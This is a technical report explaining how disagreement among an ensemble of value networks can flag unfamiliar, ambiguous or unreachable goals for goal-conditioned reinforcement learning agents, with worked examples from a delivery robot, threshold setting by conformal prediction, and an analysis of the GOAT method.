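# Ensemble disagreement as a detector of unfamiliar goals in goal-conditioned agents

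## Goal-conditioned agents and the ways a goal can be unfamiliar

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. In the simplest setting, the agent learns one task, such as winning a particular game. A goal-conditioned agent learns many tasks, because the task is part of its input. At each step it receives a description of its situation (the state) and of what it should bring about (the goal), and it outputs an action. The goal may be a pair of coordinates, a picture of the desired scene or a sentence in English.

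A goal-conditioned agent will act on any goal written in the right format, even one unlike anything in its training. Detectors of unfamiliar goals are programs that score a goal so that the agent can stop, ask or hand over control when the score suggests a problem. One proposed method trains several networks for the same task and measures how much their outputs disagree. Whether this works depends a good deal on what "unfamiliar" means, because the word covers at least four situations that call for different responses.

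### Making the goal an input

Suppose a delivery robot moves around the ground floor of an office building, on a map of one-metre squares. The state *s* is the square it stands on, and the goal *g* is the square it should reach. The agent's policy, π(a | s, g), gives the probability of each action *a* (a step north, south, east or west) given that state and goal. Its goal-conditioned value function, V(s, g), is a learned estimate of how well the agent will do at reaching *g* from *s*. Q(s, a, g) estimates the same thing when the agent takes action *a* first. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) introduced single networks that estimate such values and generalise over goals as well as states.

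The usual reward is sparse: 1 when the agent has reached the goal, to within some tolerance, and 0 otherwise, with no partial credit for getting closer. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, write it as

r(s, a, g) = 1[ ‖φ(s) − g‖² ≤ δ ],

where φ(s) is the goal that state *s* achieves (here, simply the robot's position), δ is the tolerance, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds. The value is the expected sum of future rewards, with a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay:

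V(s, g) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, g) ].

If the episode ends on arrival there is only one reward to count. The formula then shrinks to V(s, g) = E[γᵀ], where T is the number of steps the agent takes to reach *g*, as Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, point out. With γ = 0.9, a goal that the robot reliably reaches in four steps has a value of 0.66, one that takes twenty steps has 0.12, and one it never reaches has 0. (Many papers use −1 and 0 in place of 0 and 1, which changes the scale and little else.)

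Sparse rewards save engineers the work of designing hints, but an untrained agent almost never earns a reward. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues demonstrated this problem in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) with a toy puzzle in which the state is a string of bits, each action flips one bit, and the goal is a target string. DQN (deep Q-network), a standard value-learning algorithm, solved the puzzle only up to 13 bits. With the paper's technique, now usually called hindsight relabelling, DQN solved it up to 50 bits.

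Relabelling lets the robot learn from trips that miss their goal. Suppose it sets out for square (8, 2), wanders for ten steps and stops at (5, 2). Every reward under the original goal is 0, so the robot learns next to nothing from the trip. The training program therefore stores the same ten steps a second time with (5, 2) as the goal. The last step now earns a 1, and the trip becomes a good example of how to reach (5, 2). Changing the goal afterwards is legitimate because the goal affects which actions the robot chooses but not where a given action takes it. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) states two assumptions behind relabelling: each goal has a success-or-nothing reward, and some function maps every state to the one goal it achieves. Coordinates satisfy both easily. An instruction such as "tidy the lobby" fits the second less well, since one state of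 the lobby may satisfy dozens of different instructions.

### What training leaves out

A floor of 200 squares has 39,800 pairs of a start and a different goal. A twenty-step trip touches at most 21 squares, so relabelling it can produce at most 210 of these pairs. More trips help only to the extent that they go somewhere different.

Training data often lacks some pairs of starting state and goal, even when it contains both states. Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, give a five-state example in which one data-collecting policy passes from state 2 to state 3, another passes from 3 to 4, and neither ever goes from 2 to 4, so no amount of data from these two policies would include that trip. Real datasets have the same kind of gap whenever different people, routes or instructions produce different parts of them. In mazes built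 to have such gaps, the group trained one imitation-learning agent on ten million steps of data, ten times the original amount, and its success on the missing pairs hardly improved.

Relabelling adds its own bias. Its common versions take the substitute goal from the same episode, often from a later point, so the extra pairs show the agent goals it can reach. A goal that the agent could never have reached from a given state enters the data only if someone happened to command it. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) traces a class of errors to this gap, in which value estimates for impossible goals are high because no training example lowered them.

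The network still produces a number for every missing pair. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero below a threshold and follow a straight line above it, so the network computes a function made of straight pieces. The training data determine where the pieces go. Beyond the last data point, the outermost piece continues in a straight line, as *Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains with networks that fit the curve x² between −3 and 3. If the last piece has a slope of about 6, its output at x = 10 will be near 51, but the right answer is 100. Nothing in the computation marks the 51 as a guess; the network responds "with the same fluency it shows on familiar input". *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) proves that the confidence scores of classifiers made of such pieces can become arbitrarily high far from the data.

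*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move away from the training data, outputs often drift towards a constant close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. This is reassuring for a classifier, where the constant tends to mean low confidence, but less so for a value function. The best guess made without the input is then something like the average value in training, and an estimate of 0.4 for an unfamiliar goal looks exactly like an estimate of 0.4 for a goal nine steps down the corridor.

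A single value does not show whether training supports it, so a detector has to estimate that separately. Researchers usually frame this as separating two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the task itself. For example, if a fire door on the robot's route jams at random one morning in five, no number of further trips will settle whether it jams tomorrow. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that this holds only within a chosen model. A sensor on the hinge might make the jams predictable. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data, and more relevant data would reduce it. A detector of unfamiliar goals should respond to epistemic uncertainty and ignore aleatoric uncertainty.

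More data removes epistemic uncertainty only if the data are relevant. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the textbook definition, which omits this condition, does not hold in general. In Young's example, a hidden coin toss fixes the answer to question B, while all the training data concern question A, whose answers are independent coin tosses. A million more answers to A would leave the uncertainty about B at exactly one bit, although a single answer to B would remove it. Young therefore distinguishes epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce from epistemic uncertainty that only data from elsewhere can reduce. Much of what makes a goal unfamiliar is of the second kind. For example, an agent trained only on the ground floor of one building would learn nothing about a building across the road from another thousand trips around that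 floor.

### Four kinds of unfamiliarity

A *new goal* lies outside the range of goals in the training data. For example, the office opens an annex to the north, and the robot, whose training goals all had north coordinates below 20, receives a goal at 35. A detector should give this goal a higher score than it gives familiar goals. How the robot responds to the score is a separate choice, which would reasonably depend on how serious a failure would be. It might continue slowly along an empty corridor but ask before proceeding near a staircase.

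A *new pairing* is a state and a goal that are each familiar but never occurred together in training. For example, all the robot's training trips ran either from the west wing to the lobby or from the lobby to the east wing, and now someone sends it from the west wing to the east wing. A check on the goal alone will miss this, because the east wing appears thousands of times in the data. The detector has to evaluate the state and the goal together, and it should flag the pair only if the agent cannot combine the two halves of the route.

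That ability varies a lot. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, trained agents to carry boxes between neighbouring quarters of a 6×6 board, then tested them on moves to the diagonally opposite quarter. DQN was near-perfect with one box and fell to 0% with four. Unfamiliar states explain part of that drop, because an agent moving several boxes tends to reach arrangements that never appeared in training. In a companion task that kept every state familiar, the agents handled new pairings of start and goal much better, and larger networks narrowed the remaining gap. The problem persists in 2026. The best method in *MSPR* (2026) breaks the route into subgoals. On a benchmark of tasks that require joining fragments of different trajectories, it averages 87% when given exact states and 57% when given images. *Imagining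 Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) finds that a goal-conditioned imitation policy does moderately well on such tasks in small mazes but struggles in larger ones.

An *unmastered goal* is one the agent has trained on but cannot yet reach reliably. For example, a robot may have tried to reach the desk behind the narrow doorway five hundred times and got through on sixty of them. The robot has had ample exposure to this goal, so a detector of unfamiliar goals should ideally not flag it, and the value function's low estimate already signals the difficulty. In practice, unmastered and new goals are hard to tell apart. *Automatic Curriculum Learning through Value Disagreement* (Zhang, Abbeel and Pinto, 2020) describes value estimates during training as confidently high for easy goals, confidently low for goals far too hard, and uncertain for goals in between,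 where the agent sometimes succeeds. That uncertainty is useful for choosing what to practise next, but it would mislead as an alarm for unfamiliar goals, because an unmastered goal calls for more practice of the same kind, while a new goal requires data from somewhere else.

An *ambiguous goal* separates features that always went together in training, so several readings of it fit the data. Suppose the robot's goal in every training trip was a picture of a blue mat in the north corner. A cleaner then moves the mat to the south corner, and the robot receives a picture of it there. The training data fit both "go to the blue mat" and "go to the north corner". *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the general condition, in which features predict reward together in training but separate afterwards. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement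 Learning* (2023) studies agents that trained on a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. The detector should prompt the robot to ask the user which reading they meant. Ambiguous goals may be the hardest of the four kinds to catch, because each ingredient of the goal is familiar. The robot can also travel to the wrong corner quickly and competently, so there is no low value to give a warning. Young's distinction applies here, since a single rewarded trip with the mat elsewhere would settle which reading is right, however many trips to its old place had failed to do so.

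### New but easy, familiar but impossible

Experiments by Yang, Lin and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliarity of a goal only loosely predicts whether an agent will fail at it. They trained simulated robot arms and hands on fixed datasets that covered part of the workspace and tested them on 26 tasks, 17 of them outside the training range. (Four of the 17 change only the object's starting position, so they involve a new state rather than a new goal.) Success rates varied widely between tasks with new goals. An arm whose data covered only reaching to the right side reached targets on the left at least 99% of the time under both versions of the group's method. When the task was to slide a puck to targets farther away than any in the data, the same two versions succeeded 25% and 29% of the time, compared with 77% for near targets.

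Whether an agent fails at an unfamiliar goal depends on the learning method as well as the goal. In one task, the training data covered lifting an object to low positions, and the test goals were high positions. With the same dataset, plain imitation succeeded 3% of the time and the better version of the group's method succeeded 78% of the time. A goal's distance from the training data is therefore a weak guide to whether a particular agent will fail at it.

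A familiar goal can also be unreachable. Zhao and colleagues built a small game in which the agent must collect a sword and a shield, and can never put either down. Once it holds the sword, it can't reach any state without the sword, although training was full of such states. Yang, Mustafin and colleagues give a simpler example with two sealed rooms. The agent can start in either room, so the same floor tile is reachable in some episodes and not in others. They call a goal reachable from a state if some policy gets there in bounded expected time. By that definition the true value of an unreachable goal is 0, but a learned estimate may well be different. Strictly, each of these examples also pairs a state and a goal in a new way, since no trip could ever have connected them. The route from the west wing to the east wing is a new pairing too, but the robot can walk it in a minute. A detector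 that reports only whether a pair is new would treat these reachable and unreachable goals alike.

The simplest safeguard, refusing any goal that training did not cover, would also reject many goals the agent can reach. Across the 17 tasks outside the training range, Yang, Lin and colleagues' two versions succeeded 68% and 71% of the time on average, compared with 90% and 91% on the familiar ones. Refusing all the unfamiliar tasks would have prevented about three failures in every ten attempts, but lost about seven successes. That is a poor choice in a simulator, where missing a target does no harm, but it might be reasonable for a robot carrying something hot past people. Refusal also has risks when the agent must still do something. Zhao and colleagues note that a planner that wrongly rejects a feasible target may choose a riskier alternative, including a target it cannot reach.

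## From an ensemble to a disagreement score and an alarm

One way to find out whether training supports a value estimate is to train the same kind of network several times and compare the answers. Where the training data settle the answer, the networks should agree. Elsewhere each network's output depends on accidents of its own training, and those accidents differ. The set of networks is an ensemble, and each network in it is a member. Turning an ensemble into an alarm takes four steps:

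1. Train K members to estimate the same quantity, for example the value V(s, g).
2. Give every member the same current state and the same goal.
3. Compute the disagreement, which is the spread of the K outputs and usually their standard deviation.
4. Compare the disagreement with a threshold chosen in advance, and raise an alarm if it is higher.

Zhang and colleagues carry out the first three steps. They score each goal by the standard deviation of K value estimates and select practice goals with probability proportional to that score. Their ensemble is a separate module that learns from the agent's recorded experience and leaves the policy's learning algorithm unchanged, so an engineer could in principle add such a detector to an existing agent. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of unusual situations in reinforcement learning, includes ensemble disagreement among its methods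 but describes it as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty rather than a comprehensive anomaly score.

### Two ways to make members differ

Something has to vary between the K networks, because if they start from the same weights and see the same data in the same order, they end up identical and their disagreement is zero for every goal.

A bootstrapped ensemble trains each member on a different random sample of the data. The training program draws N times from the N recorded examples, putting each example back after drawing it. Some examples appear several times in a sample and others not at all, and on average a member trains on about 63% of the distinct examples. If the delivery robot has 1,000 recorded trips and only one reached the boiler room, roughly 37% of the members will never train on that trip. If fifty trips reached it, practically every member will train on some of them. Members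 therefore tend to disagree most about goals with little data.

The members of a deep ensemble differ only in their random initial weights and the random order in which they see the training examples. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell trained every member on the full dataset and recommended five members as a default. They also tried resampling the data, which made the results worse, and they attribute this to each network seeing fewer distinct examples.

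The two methods can overlap. In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) built an ensemble of value functions to help an agent explore. Their network has shared early layers and ten separate output branches, called heads, each of which acts as a member of the ensemble. The program can store a flag with each piece of experience showing which heads may learn from it. On Atari video games, however, the group found that the amount of data the heads shared made little difference, a result they call "strange". They let every head learn from all the data, so the best-known bootstrapped ensemble in reinforcement learning did no resampling in its main experiments. Its heads differed because they started from different weights and each learned from its own predictions.

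Disagreement between networks trained from different random initial weights can indicate missing data. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared disagreement due to training randomness with disagreement due to resampling the data. They trained several networks on each of several resampled versions of a dataset, then split the total disagreement into these two parts. Across four classification tasks, the resampling part was on average only 0.21 to 0.55 times as large as the training-randomness part. Ranking test inputs by an ordinary deep ensemble's disagreement also gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the training-randomness part, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.96. This is decent evidence that deep ensembles capture most of what a full bootstrap would, with much less computation. But none of the tasks involved reinforcement learning, and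 the supporting theory assumes plentiful data and a model that can represent the truth. Both assumptions are harder to justify for a goal far outside the training data.

### Why members agree on the data and scatter off it

Before training, each member computes a random function of the state and goal. Training changes that function only in order to reduce errors on the training examples. For extremely wide networks, the result has an exact formula. With a single training example X whose correct answer is y, it reduces to

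f(x) = f₀(x) + c · (y − f₀(X)),

where f₀ is the member's function before training and *c* measures how strongly a correction at X carries over to another input x.

At X, *c* is 1, the initial values cancel, and every member outputs y. Where no correction carries over, *c* is 0 and the member keeps its random initial output. For example, suppose the correct answer at X is 0.8. One member starts at 0.3 for X and −0.1 for a distant goal, and another starts at −0.2 and 0.5. If *c* is 0.2 for the distant goal, training moves their outputs for that goal to 0.0 and 0.7, while both output exactly 0.8 at X.

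The value of *c* depends on which inputs the network treats as similar. This similarity may not match a person's idea of it, and it is one reason all members of the ensemble can make the same mistake.

### Members that learn from their own predictions

In most machine learning, the correct answers come with the data. Value functions mostly have to produce their own. When the robot moves from state *s* to state *s′* and receives reward *r*, the training program adjusts the old estimate towards a target:

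target = r + γ V(s′, g).

Because the reward is sparse, the target for every step before the last consists entirely of the network's own estimate for the next state. (This is also called bootstrapping, confusingly, although it has nothing to do with resampling the data.)

As a result, uncertainty can spread backwards from places the data never covered. Suppose that every recorded trip passes squares A, B and C and then turns left, but that for one goal the agent's policy would turn right at C. The data don't constrain the value of turning right, so five members might estimate it at 0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.24. With γ = 0.9, each member's estimate for the step from B to C becomes 0.9 times its own estimate for the right turn, so the disagreement there is 0.22. For the step from A to B it is 0.20. The robot therefore gets its warning at A, two steps before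 the right turn, even though squares A, B and C are all familiar.

*Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede et al., 2025) uses a chain of states like this one to distinguish myopic uncertainty, which concerns the immediate step, from value uncertainty, which includes gaps in the data further along the agent's route. In its example, two quite different value functions both satisfy every equation the data supply, so the data give no basis for choosing between them. The paper also derives the general form of the formula above for networks that learn from their own predictions. An alarm for unfamiliar goals needs value uncertainty, because the first few steps towards a new goal are often ordinary.

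The warning reaches A only if each member learns from its own predictions. Many algorithms instead give all members one shared target. SAC-N, a method for learning from a fixed dataset, uses the lowest estimate in the ensemble. Leaving out a term that rewards varied actions, Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write its target as

y = r + γ minᵢ Qᵢ(s′, a′).

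*GEM* (2026) likewise trains its whole ensemble towards a single target. Designers use the minimum because value functions tend to overestimate actions that the data do not cover.

A shared target can, though, erase the disagreement that a detector relies on. In the corridor example, the lowest estimate for turning right is 0.2, so every member learns the value 0.18 for the step from B to C. The disagreement there drops from 0.22 to zero, which leaves the robot with no warning at B of the gap ahead. The members still differ at C, but by then the robot is about to make the unfamiliar turn. Chenreddy and Delage note a related danger in their own method, which replaces the ensemble with a more general distribution of estimates. Without early stopping or another form of regularisation, that distribution can collapse to a single estimate.

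Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, analysed what shared targets do to cautious value estimates, defined as the ensemble's mean minus its standard deviation. They compared these two targets for member *i*, where π(s′) is the action that the policy takes in the next state:

- Independent: yᵢ = r + γ Qᵢ(s′, π(s′))
- Shared: y = r + γ (mean of all Qᵢ(s′, π(s′)) − their standard deviation)

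With independent targets, each member's errors are carried back along the route separately, and the program measures the spread at the end. With a shared target, the program measures the spread at each step and carries the resulting penalties back, using weights that can be negative. If two steps have spreads of 0.1 and 0.3, with weights of 1 and −0.5, the total penalty is −0.05. Subtracting a negative penalty raises the estimate, so a method meant to be cautious becomes optimistic. This cannot happen with independent targets, because the penalty is based on a single standard deviation, which is never negative. In 1,000 simulations of small random problems, the group found 221 in which the shared target produced at least one optimistic estimate.

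Shared targets also did badly on a benchmark in which a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze after learning from a fixed dataset. On the two tasks in the largest maze, 64 members with independent targets scored 72.6 and 71.4 out of 100, compared with 39.6 and 47.5 for the best earlier method. Both shared-target versions failed completely, although their code differed from the independent-target version by only two lines. These experiments tested whether an ensemble helps an agent learn a good policy. Each maze had one fixed destination, and nobody measured whether disagreement could identify an unfamiliar destination.

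The analysis is still a reason to be careful when reusing an agent's existing networks. Many agents train two or more value networks, called critics, to guide their policy, and these can also serve as a detector without training a separate ensemble. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) uses disparity between critics to detect unfamiliar situations. Anyone who does this should first check whether the critics learned from a shared target. Even independent targets may not be enough. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) reports that current methods for estimating value uncertainty, most of them ensembles, remain brittle across environments, and that one difficulty is carrying the uncertainty from one step to the next.

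### Formulas for disagreement

For K value functions, the usual score is the standard deviation

σ(s, g) = √[ (1/K) Σₖ (Vₖ(s, g) − V̄(s, g))² ],

where V̄ is the mean of the K values. Some programs divide by K − 1 instead of K. With five members this raises every score by about 12%, which changes no decisions as long as the threshold comes from the same formula.

Members that estimate Q(s, a, g) also need an action to evaluate. Zanger and colleagues use the action the agent would choose. If each member instead evaluated its own highest-valued action, the score would compare the values of different actions, and members could all output 0.8 for a goal even when those actions were moves in opposite directions.

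The standard deviation compares each member's estimate of the average outcome, so it does not show how much outcomes vary around that average. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, separate the two with members that each predict a whole distribution of outcomes, described by its quantiles (the levels below which given fractions of outcomes fall). Write θₖ(τ) for member *k*'s estimate of quantile τ. The two measures are then

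- epistemic: the average over τ of the variance of θₖ(τ) across members;
- aleatoric: the variance over τ of the members' average θ(τ).

If all the members predict the same mixture of quick trips and failures for the route with the jamming fire door, the epistemic measure is zero and the aleatoric measure is large. The group uses these measures to choose which past experiences an agent should learn from again. It also adds a term for the distance between the members' predictions and the training target, because members can agree and still be wrong. A detector cannot use this term, because computing the target requires the reward and the next state, which are unavailable when the robot has only just received the goal.

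An ensemble of policies needs a different formula, because its members output actions. If an action is a list of numbers, such as the speeds of a robot's joints, one can use the average squared distance from the mean action:

D(s, g) = (1/K) Σₖ ‖aₖ − ā‖².

This is simple, but it treats every difference in action as a sign that the goal is unfamiliar. If a pillar stands in the middle of the lobby, some members may pass it on the left and others on the right. Their actions are far apart, but both routes are fine and the goal may be familiar.

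If the members output probabilities instead, mutual information handles such cases better. It uses entropy, written H, which measures how undecided a probability distribution is. Certainty has an entropy of 0 bits, and an even choice between two options has 1 bit. The score is the entropy of the average policy minus the average entropy of the individual policies:

I(s, g) = H( (1/K) Σₖ πₖ ) − (1/K) Σₖ H(πₖ).

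Suppose every member assigns 50% probability to each side of the pillar. The average policy and each member's policy have 1 bit of entropy, so the score is 0. Now suppose two of four members are certain to go left and the other two are certain to go right. The average policy is still 50:50, but each member's own entropy is 0, so the score is 1 bit. Mutual information measures how much an action would reveal about which member chose it. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues define disagreement as the total divergence of the members' predictions from the ensemble's average prediction, which is K times the mutual information.

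Mutual information only partly solves the pillar problem, since training may leave each member certain of one side even though both are good. It also weights differences unevenly. Jain and Bates show that, for a choice between two options, it weights a small variance in the members' probabilities in proportion to 1/[2p(1 − p)], where *p* is the true probability of one option. The same small disagreement therefore scores about five times as high when *p* is around 95% as when it is around 50%. For robot policies that generate actions by gradually refining random noise, researchers can compare the velocity fields that steer the refinement.

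### Five critics and four goals

The table gives the values that five critics might assign to four goals, with an alarm threshold of 0.05.

| Goal | Values from the five critics | Mean | Standard deviation | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.82, 0.80, 0.81, 0.83, 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.014 | No |
| New | 0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Hopeless | 0.01, 0, 0.02, 0, 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.007 | No |
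| Misread by all five | 0.88, 0.90, 0.87, 0.89, 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.014 | No |

Only the new goal raises an alarm. Its mean value of 0.56 would have given no warning.

The hopeless goal has the lowest disagreement, since the critics all predict that the agent will fail. A second rule could catch it, for example one that stops the robot whenever the mean value falls below 0.1. That rule would also stop the robot on long but good routes, since discounting at γ = 0.9 puts the value of a reliable 22-step trip just below 0.1.

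Neither rule flags the misread goal, because its disagreement is the same as the familiar goal's and its mean is higher. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues saw a similar case when they trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them letters. The networks agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1.

Five members also give a rather noisy measurement of disagreement. Zanger and colleagues derive how much the measured variance changes from one ensemble to another, again for infinitely wide networks. By their formula, the standard deviation measured with five members (dividing by K − 1) falls between 0.42 and 1.54 times its true value in nine out of ten ensembles. With 35 members, the range is 0.80 to 1.20. If the alarm threshold is 0.05, this noise hardly matters for a goal whose true disagreement is 0.24. But if the true disagreement is 0.06, about 40% of five-member ensembles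 would miss the goal, compared with about 9% of 35-member ensembles. Larger ensembles train more slowly. In Ghasemipour and colleagues' tests, four separate networks trained at 0.64 times the speed of a single one, and 64 networks at 0.11 times.

### Setting the threshold

The threshold of 0.05 in the table is arbitrary. A disagreement of 0.05 does not mean that the true value lies within 0.05 of the mean, and another ensemble trained on the same data could give systematically higher or lower scores. The threshold therefore has to come from the scores this ensemble gives to familiar goals.

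Conformal prediction, a statistical method, does this with very few assumptions. The engineer keeps 99 familiar goals, each with its starting state, out of training, because members fit their training examples closely and scores on training goals would be misleadingly low. The engineer then computes the 99 scores, sorts them, and takes the 95th smallest as the threshold.

If another familiar goal comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks among them. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 96th or higher, which has a probability of 5%. Ties can only reduce the number of alarms, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however good or bad the ensemble is. For *n* goals and a false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score whose rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A limit of 5% needs at least 19 goals.

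The 5% is an average over possible sets of 99 goals. For any one set, the long-run false-alarm rate will probably be between 2% and 9%. With 999 goals, the range narrows to roughly 4% to 6%. The limit also depends on familiar goals arriving in the same mixture as before. If the office starts sending most deliveries to the wing with the least training data, false alarms will probably become more common, even though every goal is still familiar.

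Another problem is that checking the score repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely during a trip. A robot that checks at each of twenty steps, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each time, would stop on 64% of its familiar trips. Scores at neighbouring steps are usually similar, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 5%. Setting the threshold from the highest score on each held-out trip corrects for this.

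Conformal prediction does not limit the rate of missed alarms, because it sets the threshold without using scores from unfamiliar goals. An ensemble whose outputs were pure noise would meet the 5% limit on false alarms but catch only about 5% of unfamiliar goals. Estimating the detection rate requires a test set of unfamiliar goals, and the estimate applies only to goals like those in the set.

Some experiments avoid choosing a threshold. Zanger and colleagues have the agent reject a fixed number of the available tasks, those with the highest uncertainty. This tests whether the score ranks tasks correctly, but the agent has to reject some tasks even if all of them are familiar. AUROC is a common summary of the ranking. It is the chance that a detector scores a random unfamiliar case above a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

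Even a detector that ranks goals well by unfamiliarity can produce mostly false alarms if unfamiliar goals are rare. Suppose the robot receives 1,000 goals, of which 20 are unfamiliar, and the detector raises an alarm for 80% of unfamiliar goals and 5% of familiar ones. It catches 16 of the 20 unfamiliar goals and raises 49 false alarms on the 980 familiar ones. Only about a quarter of the 65 alarms are correct, and people who answer them may well start to ignore them. If 200 of the 1,000 goals were unfamiliar, the same detector would raise 160 correct alarms and 40 false ones.

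If 20 of 1,000 goals are unfamiliar and the detector catches 16 of them, the false-alarm rate must be at most about 1.6% for at least half of the alarms to be correct. The engineer can lower the rate by raising the threshold. With 99 held-out goals, the strictest limit the engineer can set is 1%, using the highest held-out score as the threshold. Raising the threshold will usually make the detector miss more unfamiliar goals too, and how many depends on how far their scores lie above those of familiar goals.

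## What disagreement among value functions measures

An alarm based on disagreement assumes that value functions disagree most about goals with little training data. Researchers also use disagreement to choose which goals an agent should practise, but there they usually take it to mean that the agent reaches the goal on some attempts and fails on others. This report calls the first interpretation the density reading and the second the competence reading.

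Two of the delivery robot's goals show why the difference matters. The first is the desk behind the narrow doorway, which the robot has reached on 60 of 500 attempts. Under the density reading, the members should agree about this desk because they have plenty of data on it, but under the competence reading they should disagree. The second is the annex, which never appeared in training. If the annex is locked, the members should still disagree about it under the density reading, but under the competence reading they should agree that the robot cannot reach it, so an alarm based on their disagreement would not go off.

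### Attempts and success rates in a table

The density reading is easiest to derive when nothing learned about one goal affects the estimate for another. Suppose the value function is a table with a separate entry for every pair of start and goal, and each entry stores the average outcome of the robot's attempts, counting 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. (This ignores discounting.) After *n* attempts with outcomes y₁ to yₙ, a bootstrapped member stores the mean of *n* outcomes resampled from that list. A single draw has variance

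σ̂² = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where ȳ is the average of the recorded outcomes. The draws are independent, so the variance of their mean is

Var(Vₖ) = (1/n²) · nσ̂² = σ̂²/n.

The disagreement is the square root of this, σ̂/√n, and four times as many attempts halve it.

The numerator matters too. If a fraction *p* of the attempts succeeded, σ̂² equals p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and zero when every attempt had the same result. Some examples:

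| Attempts | Successes | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.014 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |

Even here, disagreement measures scarcity only among goals with similar success rates. Among goals with equal numbers of attempts, it measures how mixed the results were, which roughly matches the competence reading. The last row is a problem for a detector, because four lucky trips produce the same perfect agreement as a thousand reliable ones. If a pair has no attempts, there is nothing to resample, so each member keeps its starting value. If the programmer set every entry to zero, the members agree completely about that goal without any data on it.

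Neural networks share parameters between entries, and most of the ensembles discussed below do not resample their data in this way. Much of their disagreement comes from different starting weights. More data reduce this disagreement too, because repeated updates bring the members closer together. If each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way towards a common target, ten updates leave 35% of the original difference between two members, and fifty leave about 0.5%. In *DISCOVER*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2025) explain their ensemble similarly, saying that its members converge on examples they have trained on often enough and differ more on examples they have rarely or never encountered. On this account, the members keep all of their initial disagreement about a goal with no data, so a detector can use that disagreement to identify the goal as unfamiliar.

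### GOAT: disagreement as a substitute for data density

GOAT, which Yang and colleagues tested on 26 robot tasks, uses disagreement among its value functions as a sign of scarce data. It imitates the actions in a fixed dataset, giving extra weight to actions with high estimated value and to state-goal pairs that seem to have little data.

The extra weight on scarce data comes from a worst-case argument. Suppose 900 of the delivery robot's trips went to the west wing and 100 to the east wing, and nobody knows where future goals will lie. In the worst case, they all lie in the east. Counting each eastern trip nine times as heavily gives the two wings equal total weight, and the group proves that equal weighting minimises the largest possible gap between training and test conditions. The argument covers rare goals better than new ones, because a wing with no trips has no data to reweight.

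Density is hard to estimate when a state and goal consist of dozens of numbers, so GOAT substitutes disagreement. Five Q-networks, each learning from its own predictions, evaluate the action that the policy would take. GOAT computes their standard deviation, rescales it to lie between 0 and 1 using the lowest and highest recent scores, and converts the rescaled score σₙ into a weight:

u(s, g) = min(1, tanh(w · σₙ(s, g)) + 0.5).

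The setting *w* controls how quickly the weight rises with disagreement. The weight is 0.5 at the lowest disagreement and can't exceed 1, so the most uncertain examples count at most twice as much as the least uncertain ones. The group searched four values of *w* for each family of tasks and found that the best value was unstable.

The group justifies the substitution with an earlier theoretical result that disagreement in tabular problems is roughly inversely proportional to density. In the table of averages above, the variance follows this relationship at a fixed success rate, while the standard deviation falls more slowly, as 1/√n. The difference matters little for GOAT, which needs only a rough ranking.

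The group also checked this directly in a simple task where a point moves around a plane. They plotted the reciprocal of disagreement for goals on a 21 × 21 grid, always starting from the centre, and it was larger near places reached more often in the training data. This supports the density reading in a goal-conditioned agent, but it is only one map of one easy task, and the group does not report a correlation.

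Another of their analyses fits the density reading less well. They ranked 10,000 relabelled training examples by disagreement, and the high-ranking examples had larger imitation errors and greater distances between state and goal. Distant state-goal pairs may well be rarer in the data, but they are also harder, so this result is compatible with either reading.

### What GOAT's results test

GOAT succeeded on 67.9% of attempts at the 17 tasks outside its training range. When the group added GOAT's components to plain imitation one at a time, the disagreement weight raised the success rate from 63.4% to 67.9%. The gain seems real but is not large compared with the effect of other choices, such as ensemble size. Changing the ensemble from five members lowered the rate to 64.0% with two, 66.7% with three and 65.3% with seven. The two-member result is barely above the 63.4% achieved without the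 weight.

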